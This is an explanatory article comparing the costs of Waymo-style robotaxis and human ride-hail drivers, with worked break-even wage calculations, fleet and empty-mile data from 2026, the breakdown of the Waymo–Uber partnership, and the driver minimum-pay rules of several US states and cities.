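# Robotaxis and human ride-hail drivers: costs, minimum pay and the effect on city labour markets

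## How do robotaxis and human-driven ride-hailing work as businesses?

Ride-hailing is the sale of car trips through a phone app. A ride-hail platform such as Uber or Lyft matches riders with nearby cars and sets both the fare and the driver's pay. For most of the industry's history, the drivers were people, who usually owned or rented their cars. A robotaxi is a car in a company's fleet that carries paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Baidu and other companies run robotaxis in several Chinese cities.

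Robotaxis and human-driven ride-hailing are close substitutes for passengers, but their finances are quite different, including how each business handles the cost of hours when nobody wants a ride.

### A trip with a human driver

Suppose a rider pays $20 for a five-mile trip (the figures here are invented). Of that, $1.50 goes to taxes, airport charges and other public fees, and $3.50 goes to commercial insurance, which the platform buys because a driver's personal policy normally excludes paid trips. The platform keeps $4 for running the app, processing the payment, handling complaints and making a profit. The driver receives the remaining $11.

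That $11 has to cover fuel, tyres, repairs, personal insurance and the car's loss of value. These costs build up on every mile, including the miles with no passenger. If the driver covered one mile while waiting for the request and two more to reach the rider, the whole job took eight miles. At 40 cents a mile, the car cost $3.20, which leaves $7.80 before income tax.

Hourly pay depends on which hours are counted. Suppose the driver waited 12 minutes for the request, spent 6 minutes reaching the rider and 18 minutes on the trip. Online time, meaning all the time a driver is logged in and available, is 36 minutes. Engaged time, which runs from accepting the trip to dropping the rider off, is 24 minutes. Utilization is the share of online time that is engaged, here two thirds. The driver made $27.50 per engaged hour, or $18.33 per online hour, or $13 per online hour after car costs. Many disputes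 about what drivers earn arise because people quote different measures of hourly pay.

The platform fee rate, the share of the rider's payment that the platform keeps, also depends on what is counted. In the example, it is 20% if only the platform's own $4 is counted and 37.5% if insurance is added. Drivers who compare the rider's $20 with the $11 they receive will put it at 45%.

In the third quarter of 2026, Uber's gross bookings across the whole company, roughly the total that customers paid, were $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Uber counted $14.8 billion of this, about 25%, as revenue, and its operating income was $1.4 billion, a little over 2% of bookings. Most of the money therefore passes through Uber to somebody else, and on the rides side much of that goes to drivers. The 25% is not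 Uber's fee rate on rides, however, because the total includes restaurant deliveries and Uber's accounting for revenue differs between countries.

### Contractors, outside options and monopsony

American law mostly treats ride-hail drivers as self-employed independent contractors, not employees. They choose when to log on, can turn down trips and can run the Uber and Lyft apps at the same time. But they have to supply the car, and they don't get the ordinary minimum wage, overtime pay or employer contributions to unemployment insurance. Some states and cities have since set a legal minimum for drivers' pay, which may apply per hour, mile, minute or trip.

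Where no such floor applies, a waiting driver costs the platform almost nothing. So when demand falls, or robotaxis take part of it, drivers wait longer between requests rather than being laid off, and their hourly earnings drop even though pay per trip has not changed. If the wait in the example doubles from 12 minutes to 24, the driver's net pay per online hour falls from $13 to $9.75.

Drivers stop driving when their hourly earnings fall below their outside option, which is what they could earn elsewhere. This varies a lot among drivers. A student with two free hours on a Friday night may have no better use for the time, while someone who could take a full-time warehouse job has a good alternative. As pay falls, drivers therefore leave gradually, starting with those who have good alternatives, and each departure shortens the wait a little for those who stay.

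Monopsony power is an employer's or platform's ability to hold pay down because workers have few alternatives. In a perfectly competitive labour market, a company that cut pay by a few percent would lose all its workers to rivals, but a company with monopsony power would lose only some of them. Economists measure this power using the elasticity of labour supply to the company, which is the percentage by which hours of work fall when the company cuts pay by 1%. In the textbook model, where everyone gets the same wage, a profit-maximising employer facing an elasticity of *e* pays workers a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of what an extra hour of their work brings in. Workers therefore get 80% of that amount if the elasticity is 4, and half if it is 1.

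The extent of this power is debatable. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, notes that Uber and Lyft form a duopoly in most American cities, though it focuses on riders' fares rather than drivers' pay. But a driver with both apps open can take the better offer, and it is easy to start or stop driving.

### A trip with no driver

When Waymo sells a ride through its own app, it keeps the whole fare except taxes and public fees. It doesn't have to pay a driver, but it has to supply the car, which a human driver would otherwise provide. Waymo pays for the vehicle and its sensors, electricity, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots, engineers, and remote assistance staff, who help from a distance when a car is stuck or its software can't determine how to proceed.

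Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed data for the third quarter of 2026 published by California's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in the state and drove 33.3 million miles, or about 8.2 miles per ride. The passenger was aboard for an average of 4.25 of those miles. The other 3.9 or so were empty miles, which include the drive to the pickup and any driving with no ride assigned.

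The empty share had risen from 41.1% to 47.9% in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been sending cars into areas it planned to open, or that cars may still have been poorly distributed after a two-month pause in freeway driving. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Waymo's cars also stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so extra empty driving means more of these stops, as well as more wear and electricity use.

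Human drivers cover empty miles too (three of the eight in the example above), but they pay for those miles themselves. Waymo pays for its own, and much of its spending on a car is the same whether or not anyone rides in it. A platform with human drivers can meet a Saturday-night rush because thousands of people log on with their own cars and then go home. An operator that wants to meet the same rush with robotaxis has to own enough of them, and many will be mostly idle on Tuesday morning. Utilization, the share of a vehicle's available time spent on trips, therefore largely determines whether a robotaxi is profitable. Operators can fill some of the idle time with other work. Waymo's cars in Phoenix also carry public transit passengers for Via and make deliveries for DoorDash (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*).

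### Who sells the ride

A ride-hailing service has to find riders and look after the cars, and different companies can do the two jobs. In San Francisco, Waymo sells rides through its own app and competes directly with Uber. It deals with customers itself and doesn't share the fare with a platform, but it has to build its own demand.

In Austin and Atlanta, riders can get a Waymo only through Uber. Uber also manages the cars there with a partner called Avomo, according to 钛媒体's *Waymo正考虑终止与Uber的合作关系*, a Chinese news brief. Uber dispatches both robotaxis and human-driven cars in these cities, so a rider who requests a trip may get either. In Nashville, Waymo's partner is Lyft, whose Flexdrive unit has maintained, charged and cleaned the Waymo fleet since June 2026. According to Tessier (2026), in *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo*, Lyft earns money both from rides booked in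 its app and from fees tied to keeping the cars available. Those fees are a new kind of business for Lyft, which has mostly left the upkeep of cars to their drivers.

The partnership between Waymo and Uber is breaking down. It began in 2023 in Phoenix, the only city where riders could get a Waymo through either company's app. Uber called the Phoenix project a limited pilot with about ten cars, according to 界面's *优步与Waymo结束凤凰城Robotaxi合作，优步将另寻自动驾驶合作伙伴* (2026). Both companies confirmed on 29 June 2026 that the project had ended, which riders had already noticed. Popa reports that Waymo said it ended in May. The cars returned to Waymo's own Phoenix fleet, and Uber said it was preparing a partnership there with another, unnamed robotaxi company.

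A month later Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the news, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*. Uber's exclusivity ends in January 2028, but Waymo's cars are due to stay on Uber until the contract runs out in May of that year, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. Uber becomes free to bring other robotaxi companies onto its platform in both cities.

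Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company cut ties with Uber for the sake of consistency. Whether a rider got a Waymo through Uber was "a little bit of a crapshoot", she said in an interview reported by Bloomberg and quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), and Waymo wanted its own relationship with riders. According to IT之家, people familiar with the matter said Waymo complained about how Uber routed and cleaned the cars, while Uber complained that it had too little say over where they went. The two companies have also lobbied with conflicting aims. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of trips on any platform offering robotaxis during a three-year pilot.

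A platform can also buy or finance robotaxis itself. Washenko (2026), in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*, suggested that Uber might begin to rely on its own robotaxis instead of outside partnerships. Uber had already announced a plan in July 2025 with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro for 20,000 or more robotaxis over six years. Uber or its fleet partners would own the cars, and only Uber's app would offer them. A platform that buys or finances robotaxis takes on the costs that Waymo bears in San Francisco.

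When Waymo has its own app, drivers lose trips to riders who choose to open it, but on a platform that offers both robotaxis and human drivers, the platform decides which car to send for each request. If the platform also owns the robotaxis, it has a clear incentive to keep them busy first, because it has already paid for the cars and would have to pay a driver.

### How large the fleets are

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States, in the judgment of Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, though it has quite a few competitors. On 1 September 2026, the day Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, Bloomberg published a breakdown of its fleet by city, which Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces:

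| Metropolitan area | Waymo vehicles | Service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 | more than 330 |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 | more than 120 |
| Phoenix | more than 500 | 350 |
| Austin | more than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | more than 200 | more than 100 |
| Miami | more than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | more than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | more than 50 | 60 |
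| Houston | more than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | dozens | more than 60 |
| Denver | dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | dozens | 50 |

The ten areas with actual numbers add up to at least 3,600 cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the fleet stood at 4,000 by mid-October and that Waymo planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, helped by $5 billion in new debt. Stumpf also reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. That would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, and Bloomberg still put the fleet at roughly 4,000 in early November.

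Those cars were making more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to the Bloomberg report that Slashdot quotes. Most of the trips were in California, where Hubbard puts Waymo's rides at about 357,000 a week in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier, after a weak July and August. Dividing rides by cars gives about 18 trips per vehicle per day nationally and about 24 in California, so the rate elsewhere is perhaps half California's. These figures are rough because the fleet counts are mostly minimums, come from slightly different dates, and may include cars that were charging or under repair.

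Uber's 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026 work out at about 310 million a week, roughly 600 times Waymo's number. The comparison overstates Uber's lead, because its count is worldwide and includes deliveries as well as rides. On the company's results call a year earlier, transcribed by AlphaStreet, chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi spoke of two lines of business behind the trip total, and only one, Mobility, is rides. But even if American rides made up just a tenth of Uber's trips, which is probably too low, they would outnumber Waymo's by about 60 to 1. A fleet of 20,000 robotaxis, each as busy as Waymo's cars are now, would provide around 2.5 million rides a week, less than 1% of Uber's present total.

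Close to a third of Waymo's cars operate in the San Francisco area, so these national ratios don't reflect the situation of drivers there.

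## How much cheaper is a ride without a driver's wage?

In the hypothetical $20 trip above, the driver kept $7.80 after paying for the car, or 39% of what the rider paid. An operator that removes the driver saves roughly that amount but takes on the costs of owning and running a fleet. A robotaxi can be much cheaper than a human-driven car, or more expensive, depending on those costs.

### The break-even wage

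The usual way to compare the two is by cost per passenger mile, which is total operating cost divided by the miles driven with a passenger aboard. For a human-driven car, take one hour of online time. The driver earns *w* dollars in that hour after car expenses and drives *s* miles, with and without passengers. Each mile then costs *w*/*s* for the driver and *h* for the car. Only a share *b* of the miles have a passenger aboard, and those have to pay for all the others:

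human cost per passenger mile = (*w*/*s* + *h*) / *b*

The $20 trip fits this formula. The driver made $13 an hour after car costs of 40 cents a mile, drove 13.3 miles per online hour, and had a passenger for five of every eight miles. That comes to $2.20 per passenger mile, or $11 for five miles, which is what the driver received.

A robotaxi has a yearly fixed cost *F*, which the operator owes however little the car moves. If the car drives *M* miles a year, costs *v* for each mile in electricity and wear, and has a passenger aboard for a share *a* of its miles, then:

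robotaxi cost per passenger mile = (*F*/*M* + *v*) / *a*

The break-even wage is the hourly pay at which the two costs are equal. To find it, set one formula equal to the other, multiply by *b*, subtract *h* and multiply by *s*:

break-even wage = *s* × [*b* × (*F*/*M* + *v*)/*a* − *h*]

If drivers will work for less than this, the human-driven car is cheaper. If they need more, the robotaxi is.

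Good figures for *F* are hard to find. The blog Live in the Future roughly estimates that one Ojai, Waymo's newer vehicle, costs just under $40,000 a year: $25,000 for depreciation (spread over four years), $8,000 for insurance, $5,000 for cleaning and other operations, and $1,867 for remote assistance. The passenger share of 0.52 comes from Waymo's California filing for the third quarter of 2026, and 0.60 is a common estimate for human drivers. The other inputs are illustrative: 50,000 miles a year and 30 cents a mile for the robotaxi, and 15 miles an hour and 35 cents a mile for the human-driven car.

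With these numbers, the robotaxi costs $1.10 for every mile it drives and about $2.12 per passenger mile. The break-even wage is about $13.80 an hour.

The median taxi driver in the United States earns $16.67 an hour, according to *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a paper on planning bus and taxi services. At that wage, a human-driven car costs $2.44 per passenger mile and a robotaxi is 13% cheaper, rising to 37% cheaper if the driver earns $25 an hour.

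The result is sensitive to the inputs. In the table, each row changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | Robotaxi cost per passenger mile | Break-even wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No change (a $100,000 car) | $2.12 | $13.80 |
| The car costs $175,000 | $2.84 | $20.30 |
| The car costs $45,000 | $1.59 | $9.00 |
| The car drives 30,000 miles a year | $3.14 | $23.00 |
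| The car drives 60,000 miles a year | $1.86 | $11.50 |
| 41.1% of miles are empty, not 48% | $1.87 | $11.60 |
| 55% of miles are empty | $2.44 | $16.80 |

Yearly mileage matters about as much as the price of the car. Waymo's California cars probably drive more than 50,000 miles a year each. They covered 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, and Bloomberg counted about 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles, which works out to about 170 miles a day per car, or 63,000 a year. The true average is probably somewhat lower, because Bloomberg's counts are minimums.

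The break-even wage also depends on the cost of the driver's own car. The transit-planning paper puts the cost of owning and running a new car at 82 cents a mile, more than twice the 35 cents used here. At 82 cents, the break-even wage drops to about $6.70. Someone who buys or rents a car to drive for Uber has to count the full cost, while someone who already owns an older hybrid for personal use need only count the fuel, wear and lost resale value from the extra miles.

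### Where insurance and platform fees come in

The formulas cover the car and the driver but leave out what the platform spends and keeps. This makes the comparison uneven on insurance, because the robotaxi's $40,000 includes commercial insurance and the human driver's 35 cents a mile does not.

In the $20 trip, the platform paid $3.50 for that insurance, or 70 cents per passenger mile. A driver in the worked example covers nine passenger miles an hour (15 miles, 60% of them with a rider), so adding this insurance to the cost of a human-driven ride lowers the break-even wage by $6.30 an hour, to about $7.50. The $3.50 was an invented figure, but leaving out any realistic amount makes human drivers look more competitive than they are.

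The platform's fee cancels out of the comparison if the same platform sells both kinds of ride and charges the same for each. When Waymo sells through its own app, it instead pays to run the app, process payments, answer complaints and advertise. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility*, which predates most of today's services, forecast that these costs and general overheads, such as legal and finance staff, would together make up the largest share of a robotaxi's total cost. The $40,000 does not include any of these costs or overheads.

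### What the operator pays for

Estimates vary widely for the cost of buying and equipping Waymo's older car, a Jaguar I-PACE with added sensors. The investment firm Social Capital puts it at up to $120,000, against roughly $25,000 for a Tesla, and attributes the difference to sensors. The Jaguar has 40 of them, including radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), while the Tesla has eight cameras. The blog post *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here* gives a figure of about $150,000, and Live in the Future gives $150,000 to $200,000, with $45,000 for Tesla's larger Model Y. Waymo hasn't confirmed any of these estimates.

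The Ojai should be cheaper than the Jaguar. The depreciation figure in the blog Live in the Future implies that an Ojai's price is about $100,000. If the blog's prices are right, replacing a Jaguar with an Ojai lowers the break-even wage from about $20 to about $14 an hour. Waymo applied in January 2026 to use the Ojai in its driverless service in California, according to a letter from the state regulator, CPUC (2026).

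**Depots and charging.** Electricity is cheap. Live in the Future budgets $5 a day for 120 miles, or about 4 cents a mile. But charging also takes time and property. According to *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026), Waymo's San Francisco fleet has relied mostly on one depot in the south-east of the city, where staff charge, clean and repair the cars. The paper estimates that the Jaguar, which has a range of about 250 miles, would run down its battery in about six hours of continuous use. A depot visit for fast charging, cleaning and safety checks takes about an hour.

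Few cars are in continuous use, however. An operator might send the Jaguar out at 80% charge and recall it at 20%, which gives it about 150 miles between charges. At 170 miles a day, it would need charging slightly more than once a day.

The timing of depot visits affects profits. Afèche and colleagues modelled a fleet whose manager decides after each trip whether a car should wait, drive empty to a busier area or return to charge. They found that the best policy sets a battery threshold for each part of the city. Cars below the threshold should return to the depot, and only those above it should look for riders elsewhere. Near the depot, recharging can make sense even when a car has plenty of battery left. In a simulation using New York taxi records from 2025, accounting for battery levels this way raised profit by at least 10.5%, and simple rules of thumb achieved more than 80% of that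 improvement.

The blog Live in the Future puts cleaning and other operations at $5,000 a year, or about $14 a day. That looks low for a car that workers clean, inspect and plug in at least once a day, and the blog has no separate line for depot rent. Its charging and maintenance figures come to about 13 cents a mile. The worked example uses 30 cents, partly to allow for costs the blog may have missed.

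At $8,000 a year, insurance adds about 31 cents to each passenger mile. It could get cheaper if robotaxis keep crashing less often. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor. Hubbard calculates a rate of 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to figures republished by Human Progress. Staffing one position around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which at an illustrative $25 an hour costs $219,000, or about $5,100 per car. Live in the Future's figure of $1,867 per car would cover only about $9 an hour, which is plausible if much of the work is done in low-wage countries but otherwise looks too low. Even $5,100 per car comes to only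 about 20 cents per passenger mile.

The California data suggest that each agent's workload is light. Four stops per hundred rides is a little less than one per car per day, so an agent covering 43 cars would handle perhaps three every two hours. Some of those stops may not have required any help, a distinction Waymo raises in a filing to the regulator.

Before carrying paying passengers in a new city, a robotaxi operator has to map the streets, test the cars and set up depots. The consultancy BCG estimates that this costs $15 million to $30 million for a new American city and can take up to two years. If the operator spreads the cost over five years, it adds $0.58 to $1.15 to every passenger mile in the worked example with 200 cars, but only $0.12 to $0.23 with 1,000. An operator that has opened a city therefore has a strong reason to put many more cars there.

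### Miles with nobody aboard

Waymo's cars drove empty for 47.9% of their miles in California in the third quarter, a setback after a long improvement. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzed the company's filings from August 2023, when paid driverless service began in San Francisco, to December 2025. Passengers were aboard for only 36% of miles in the first month. That share reached 55% to 57% by the middle of 2025 and then stopped rising. The share of miles spent driving to pickups fell steadily, probably because a bigger fleet is spread more evenly and the nearest car is closer. The share driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. In 2026, these miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in a single quarter, according to Hubbard.

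In California, the rise in empty driving from 41.1% to about 48% of miles added about 7 cents per passenger mile, counting only electricity and wear, since the operator owes the fixed costs anyway. The table suggests an increase of 25 cents because it keeps total mileage constant, so every extra empty mile replaces a paid one. In California, total mileage rose by 18%, and passenger miles also rose, by about 5%, because rides got longer. Fixed cost per passenger mile depends on how many paid miles each car drives, and nobody outside Waymo can calculate how that changed without knowing how many cars it added.

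Human drivers also cover many miles without passengers, and it isn't clear that they do much better than Waymo. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that more than 40% of ride-hail miles are empty, about the same share as Waymo's in the spring of 2026. Hunter College researchers found a bigger difference, according to Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026). They estimated that Waymo drove 0.71 empty miles for every passenger mile in California, compared with 0.49 for Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York City. On those figures, 42% of Waymo's miles were empty, compared with 33% for the New York services.

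Some of the gap is probably due to New York, where dense demand means the next rider is rarely far away. Human drivers also have a reason to park while waiting, since they pay for their own fuel. A fair test would compare the two kinds of car in the same city over the same months. If human drivers do carry a passenger for 67% of their miles, the break-even wage in the worked example rises from $13.80 to $16.

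### Cars for the busiest hours

Averages also obscure the cost of cars that an operator needs only when demand peaks, such as during commuting hours, weekend nights and bad weather. "By default, you're going to have dead time for your assets," the researcher Ashley Nunes said in the Washington Examiner's *No cost advantage for robotaxis*.

Better dispatching reduces the number of cars needed, but a fleet must still be large enough to meet peak demand. A simulation of New York's yellow cabs, *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services*, found that 8,100 automated cars could do the work of the existing 13,437. The busiest hours determined that number, and some of the cars were parked at other times.

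Suppose an operator buys an extra car that it needs for only four hours a day. At 15 miles an hour, the car drives about 22,000 miles a year. By the formula, it costs $4.09 per passenger mile, and its break-even wage is about $31.60 an hour. A car that is busy for 18 hours a day drives nearly 100,000 miles a year, and its break-even wage is about $7. Both figures assume that the cars lose value at the same rate, which understates the busy car's costs. A robotaxi can therefore easily undercut a human driver at a quiet time of day, when a small fleet is enough, but its operator would lose money by buying another car for the Friday-night rush.

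Human drivers can log off when the rush ends. In California, in the year to August 2020, they averaged 15 trips a day on Uber and 17 on Lyft in four to five hours of work, according to Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation. Waymo's San Francisco cars averaged about 18 rides a day in mid-2025, based on fleet and ride counts in the same report. A robotaxi could work nearly all day, but it gave only slightly more rides than a human driver did in those four to five hours. The human figures are old and include the first months of the pandemic, but the contrast is too large for that to explain much of it.

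Truslow and Higgins conclude that robotaxis should provide a steady base supply on platforms where human drivers cover the peaks. Lyft, which has a commercial interest in such mixed fleets, paid for the research, though the Eno Center kept editorial control. The reasoning about fixed costs is sound regardless of the funding, but the main example is weaker. In Austin, where Uber offers both robotaxis and human drivers, about 100 Waymos provided 3,631 rides a day in June 2025, or about 36 each, twice the San Francisco rate. But a small fleet on a busy platform gets the best trips, and that advantage may not last as the fleet grows. By the autumn of 2026, when Austin had more than 300 Waymos, Waymo's cars outside California averaged only about 11 rides a day.

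Operators can reduce this problem by charging and cleaning cars during quiet hours, using them for deliveries, or letting some riders wait at peak times. Letting riders wait leaves trips for human drivers, but drivers left with only rush-hour work will find it harder to earn a full day's pay.

### Estimates since 2019

People were predicting very cheap robotaxis before the services existed. In 2019 General Motors, which then owned the robotaxi company Cruise, said that ride-hailing cost around $3 a mile and that removing the driver would cut this to about $1 (Axios, *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis*, 2019).

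Nunes and a colleague at MIT, Kristen Hernandez, doubted this. They used the costs of existing San Francisco taxis to estimate what a driverless version would have to charge. *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* (Niedermeyer, 2019) lists the main inputs in their working paper: a $15,000 car, which they admitted was unrealistically cheap, a $250,000 taxi licence (medallion), $9,600 a year for insurance and $211,662 a year for remote safety staff. With a passenger aboard for 52% of miles, the robotaxi would cost between $1.58 and $6.01 a mile.

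They compared this with the cost of owning a car, not of hiring a human driver, so the study doesn't show whether Waymo or Uber is cheaper. News reports disagree on the cost of ownership. Niedermeyer gives it as 72 cents a mile and the Washington Examiner as $1.61, possibly because one figure includes the value of the owner's time. In the published version, *Autonomous taxis & public health*, Nunes and Hernandez (2020) concluded that a robotaxi carrying one rider at a time could match the cost of ownership only if every mile had a passenger and the operator cut its profit from 27 to 17 cents a mile. The first condition is impossible in practice because the car has to drive empty between riders.

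Some of the inputs have proved more accurate than others. The assumed price of the car was far too low, and Waymo doesn't need a medallion. The amount assumed for remote staff is close to the $219,000 calculated above for one seat staffed around the clock, but each of Waymo's agents now covers 43 cars, which brings the cost below $5,000 per car. The assumption about empty miles was almost exactly right. Waymo's cars carried passengers for 52.1% of their California miles in the third quarter of 2026.

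A follow-up, *Estimating the energy impact of electric, autonomous taxis* (Nunes, Huh and colleagues, 2021), included human-driven taxis. It estimates a robotaxi fare of $1.42 to $2.24 a mile, depending on how much human oversight the car needs, against $3.55 for a conventional taxi, a saving of 37% to 60%. At the low end, a 5% change in financing costs moves the fare by only a quarter of 1%, so the car makes up about 5% of the fare. Profit makes up more than a third and the licence about a fifth. Today's cars cost many times more than the one in the study, which would raise the $1.42 fare, while leaving out the licence would lower it.

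More recent estimates come mostly from consultancies and people writing for investors. The cost table on the blog Live in the Future totals about $45,700 a year for an Ojai and $65,400 for a Jaguar, using the four-year depreciation schedule from a November 2025 Bank of America analysis. If each car drives 43,800 miles a year, as the blog assumes, and is occupied for 52% of them, the cost per passenger mile is about $2.00 for the Ojai and $2.90 for the Jaguar.

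BCG puts today's early operating costs much higher, at roughly $5 to $10 per kilometre ($8 to $16 a mile), and says that robotaxis still cost more to run than human-driven ride-hailing. It expects costs in the United States to fall to about $1.30 a mile by 2035, at which point the break-even wage in the worked example would be about $6.40 an hour. BCG thinks an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars across 10 to 15 cities to break even. Waymo aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. In an older forecast, McKinsey expected robotaxi trips to start out more expensive than human-driven ones, but said they could cost 40% to 50% as much by 2030 in some places.

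Estimates of $2 a mile and of $8 or more can both be reasonable, because they measure different costs. The higher figures include the cost of opening cities and running a company, which a young business with small fleets has to spread over few rides. They help to show whether robotaxi companies can survive without outside money. The lower figures measure the cost of keeping one more car on the road in a city that is already open. They matter more for drivers in San Francisco or Phoenix, where Waymo has already paid for the software and maps and gains from adding a car as long as the car's fares cover its own costs. On those figures, a well-used Ojai is probably cheaper than a driver who needs $20 an hour, and more clearly so where the law sets a high minimum for drivers' pay.

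Operators publish very little, though their cost data would settle much of this question. Abdelhalim describes the public versions of their quarterly reports in California as highly redacted, with only monthly totals for trips, passengers and miles readable. Waymo initially claimed confidentiality over data on stopped cars at a hearing in January 2026, then released the figures voluntarily but reserved the right to withhold similar data in future. Outsiders can therefore calculate how often the cars run empty, but they have to guess what Waymo pays for vehicles, depots and depot staff.

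## How do minimum-pay rules widen the cost gap?

A wage floor, or legal minimum for driver pay, raises the cost of human-driven rides wherever drivers would otherwise earn less. It doesn't change the cost of a robotaxi ride, which has no driver to pay. The size of the effect depends on the rates and on how much of a driver's time the rule covers.

### How each rule calculates pay

New York City has had a floor since February 2019. It has one part for the car and one for the driver's time:

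minimum pay for a trip = (*c* × trip miles) / *D* + (*t* × trip minutes) / *T*

Here *c* is the cost per mile of running the car, *t* is the pay per minute of work, and *D* and *T* are the utilization rates for distance and time. The city counts miles and minutes as utilized only when a passenger is aboard, so its rates are lower than ones based on engaged time, which includes the drive to the pickup. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) set *D* at 68.5% and *T* at 53.3%. Dividing by these rates raises the pay for passenger time enough to cover average waiting and driving to pickups.

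Since 1 March 2026 the minimum has been $1.283 a mile and 68.1 cents a minute, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). Multiplied by the utilization rates, that is about 88 cents for every mile driven and $21.80 for every hour online. The part that covers the car is contentious. For drivers who own their cars, the cost items in the commission's study add up to about 74 cents a mile, compared with 52 cents in an Uber-funded study. Most of the difference comes from the cost of buying the car.

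Washington State's minimum pay covers only time and distance with a passenger aboard. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Compensation Requirements* lists the 2026 rates for trips starting in Seattle as 70 cents a minute plus $1.63 a mile, with a minimum of $6.12 a trip. Elsewhere in the state, the rates are 40 cents a minute and $1.38 a mile, with a minimum of $3.55. Seattle's per-minute rate comes to $42 an hour before mileage, which can make up for a good deal of unpaid time between trips.

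Minnesota's minimum also applies only while a rider is in the car. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 181C. Transportation Network Companies* sets it at $1.28 a mile plus 31 cents a minute, with at least $5 a trip. The company compares each driver's total earnings with the total minimum over a period of up to 14 days and makes up any shortfall. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry (2026) announced that the rates will rise to $1.33 a mile and 32 cents a minute on 1 January 2027.

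Minnesota's formula favours long, fast trips. *Transportation Network Company Driver Earnings Analysis and Pay Standard Options* (2024), a study for the state, proposed 48.7 cents a minute in the Twin Cities, plus 89 cents to $1.21 a mile depending on the benefits included. Its figures imply an average trip there of 7.9 miles in under 15 minutes. The current law sets minimum pay for that trip at about $14.60, within the study's range of $14.13 to $16.63. For a slow trip through traffic, the legal minimum is lower than under either of the study's options.

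California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage for engaged time, plus a sum for each engaged mile, averaged over up to 14 days (California Business and Professions Code, *Earnings Guarantee* (2020)). The statewide minimum wage is $16.90 in 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s Minimum Wage Rate Set to Rise to $16.90 in 2026* (2025)), so the floor is $20.28 per engaged hour, or more in cities with a higher minimum wage. The mileage payment is 37 cents, up from 30 cents in 2021 (California State Treasurer's Office, *Per-Mile Compensation Annual Adjustment for App-based Drivers*). Proposition 22 also classifies drivers as independent contractors, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 (CalChamber, *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22* (2024)).

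Massachusetts has a simpler rule, which came out of a legal settlement with Uber and Lyft in June 2024. Drivers get at least $34.48 per engaged hour, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, and the companies make up any shortfall every two weeks. Drivers pay their vehicle expenses out of that sum. The companies also owe sick pay, which adds about 71 cents per engaged hour, and a stipend worth another $3.74 an hour for a driver who has a qualifying health plan and averages 25 hours a week. A driver who gets both costs the company about $39 per engaged hour.

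The table applies the American rules to the $20 trip described earlier (five miles and 18 minutes with the rider aboard). The last two columns show pay per online hour after car costs, first with the original 12-minute wait and then with a 24-minute wait.

| Place | Time that earns pay | Minimum for the trip | Hourly pay, 12-minute wait | Hourly pay, 24-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Passenger aboard | $20.75 | $29.25 | $21.94 |
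| New York City | All online time, on average | $18.67 | $25.79 | $19.34 |
| Washington outside Seattle | Passenger aboard | $14.10 | $18.17 | $13.63 |
| Massachusetts | Engaged | $13.79 | $17.65 | $13.24 |
| Minnesota | Passenger aboard | $11.98 | $14.63 | $10.98 |
| California | Engaged | $10.70 | $12.50 | $9.38 |

The driver in the example received $11, so California's floor would not have raised the pay for that trip. The floor of $12.50 an hour is also well below the state's ordinary minimum wage. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (Ghasemi, de Ruijter and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found drivers' actual net income under Proposition 22 was also well below that wage.

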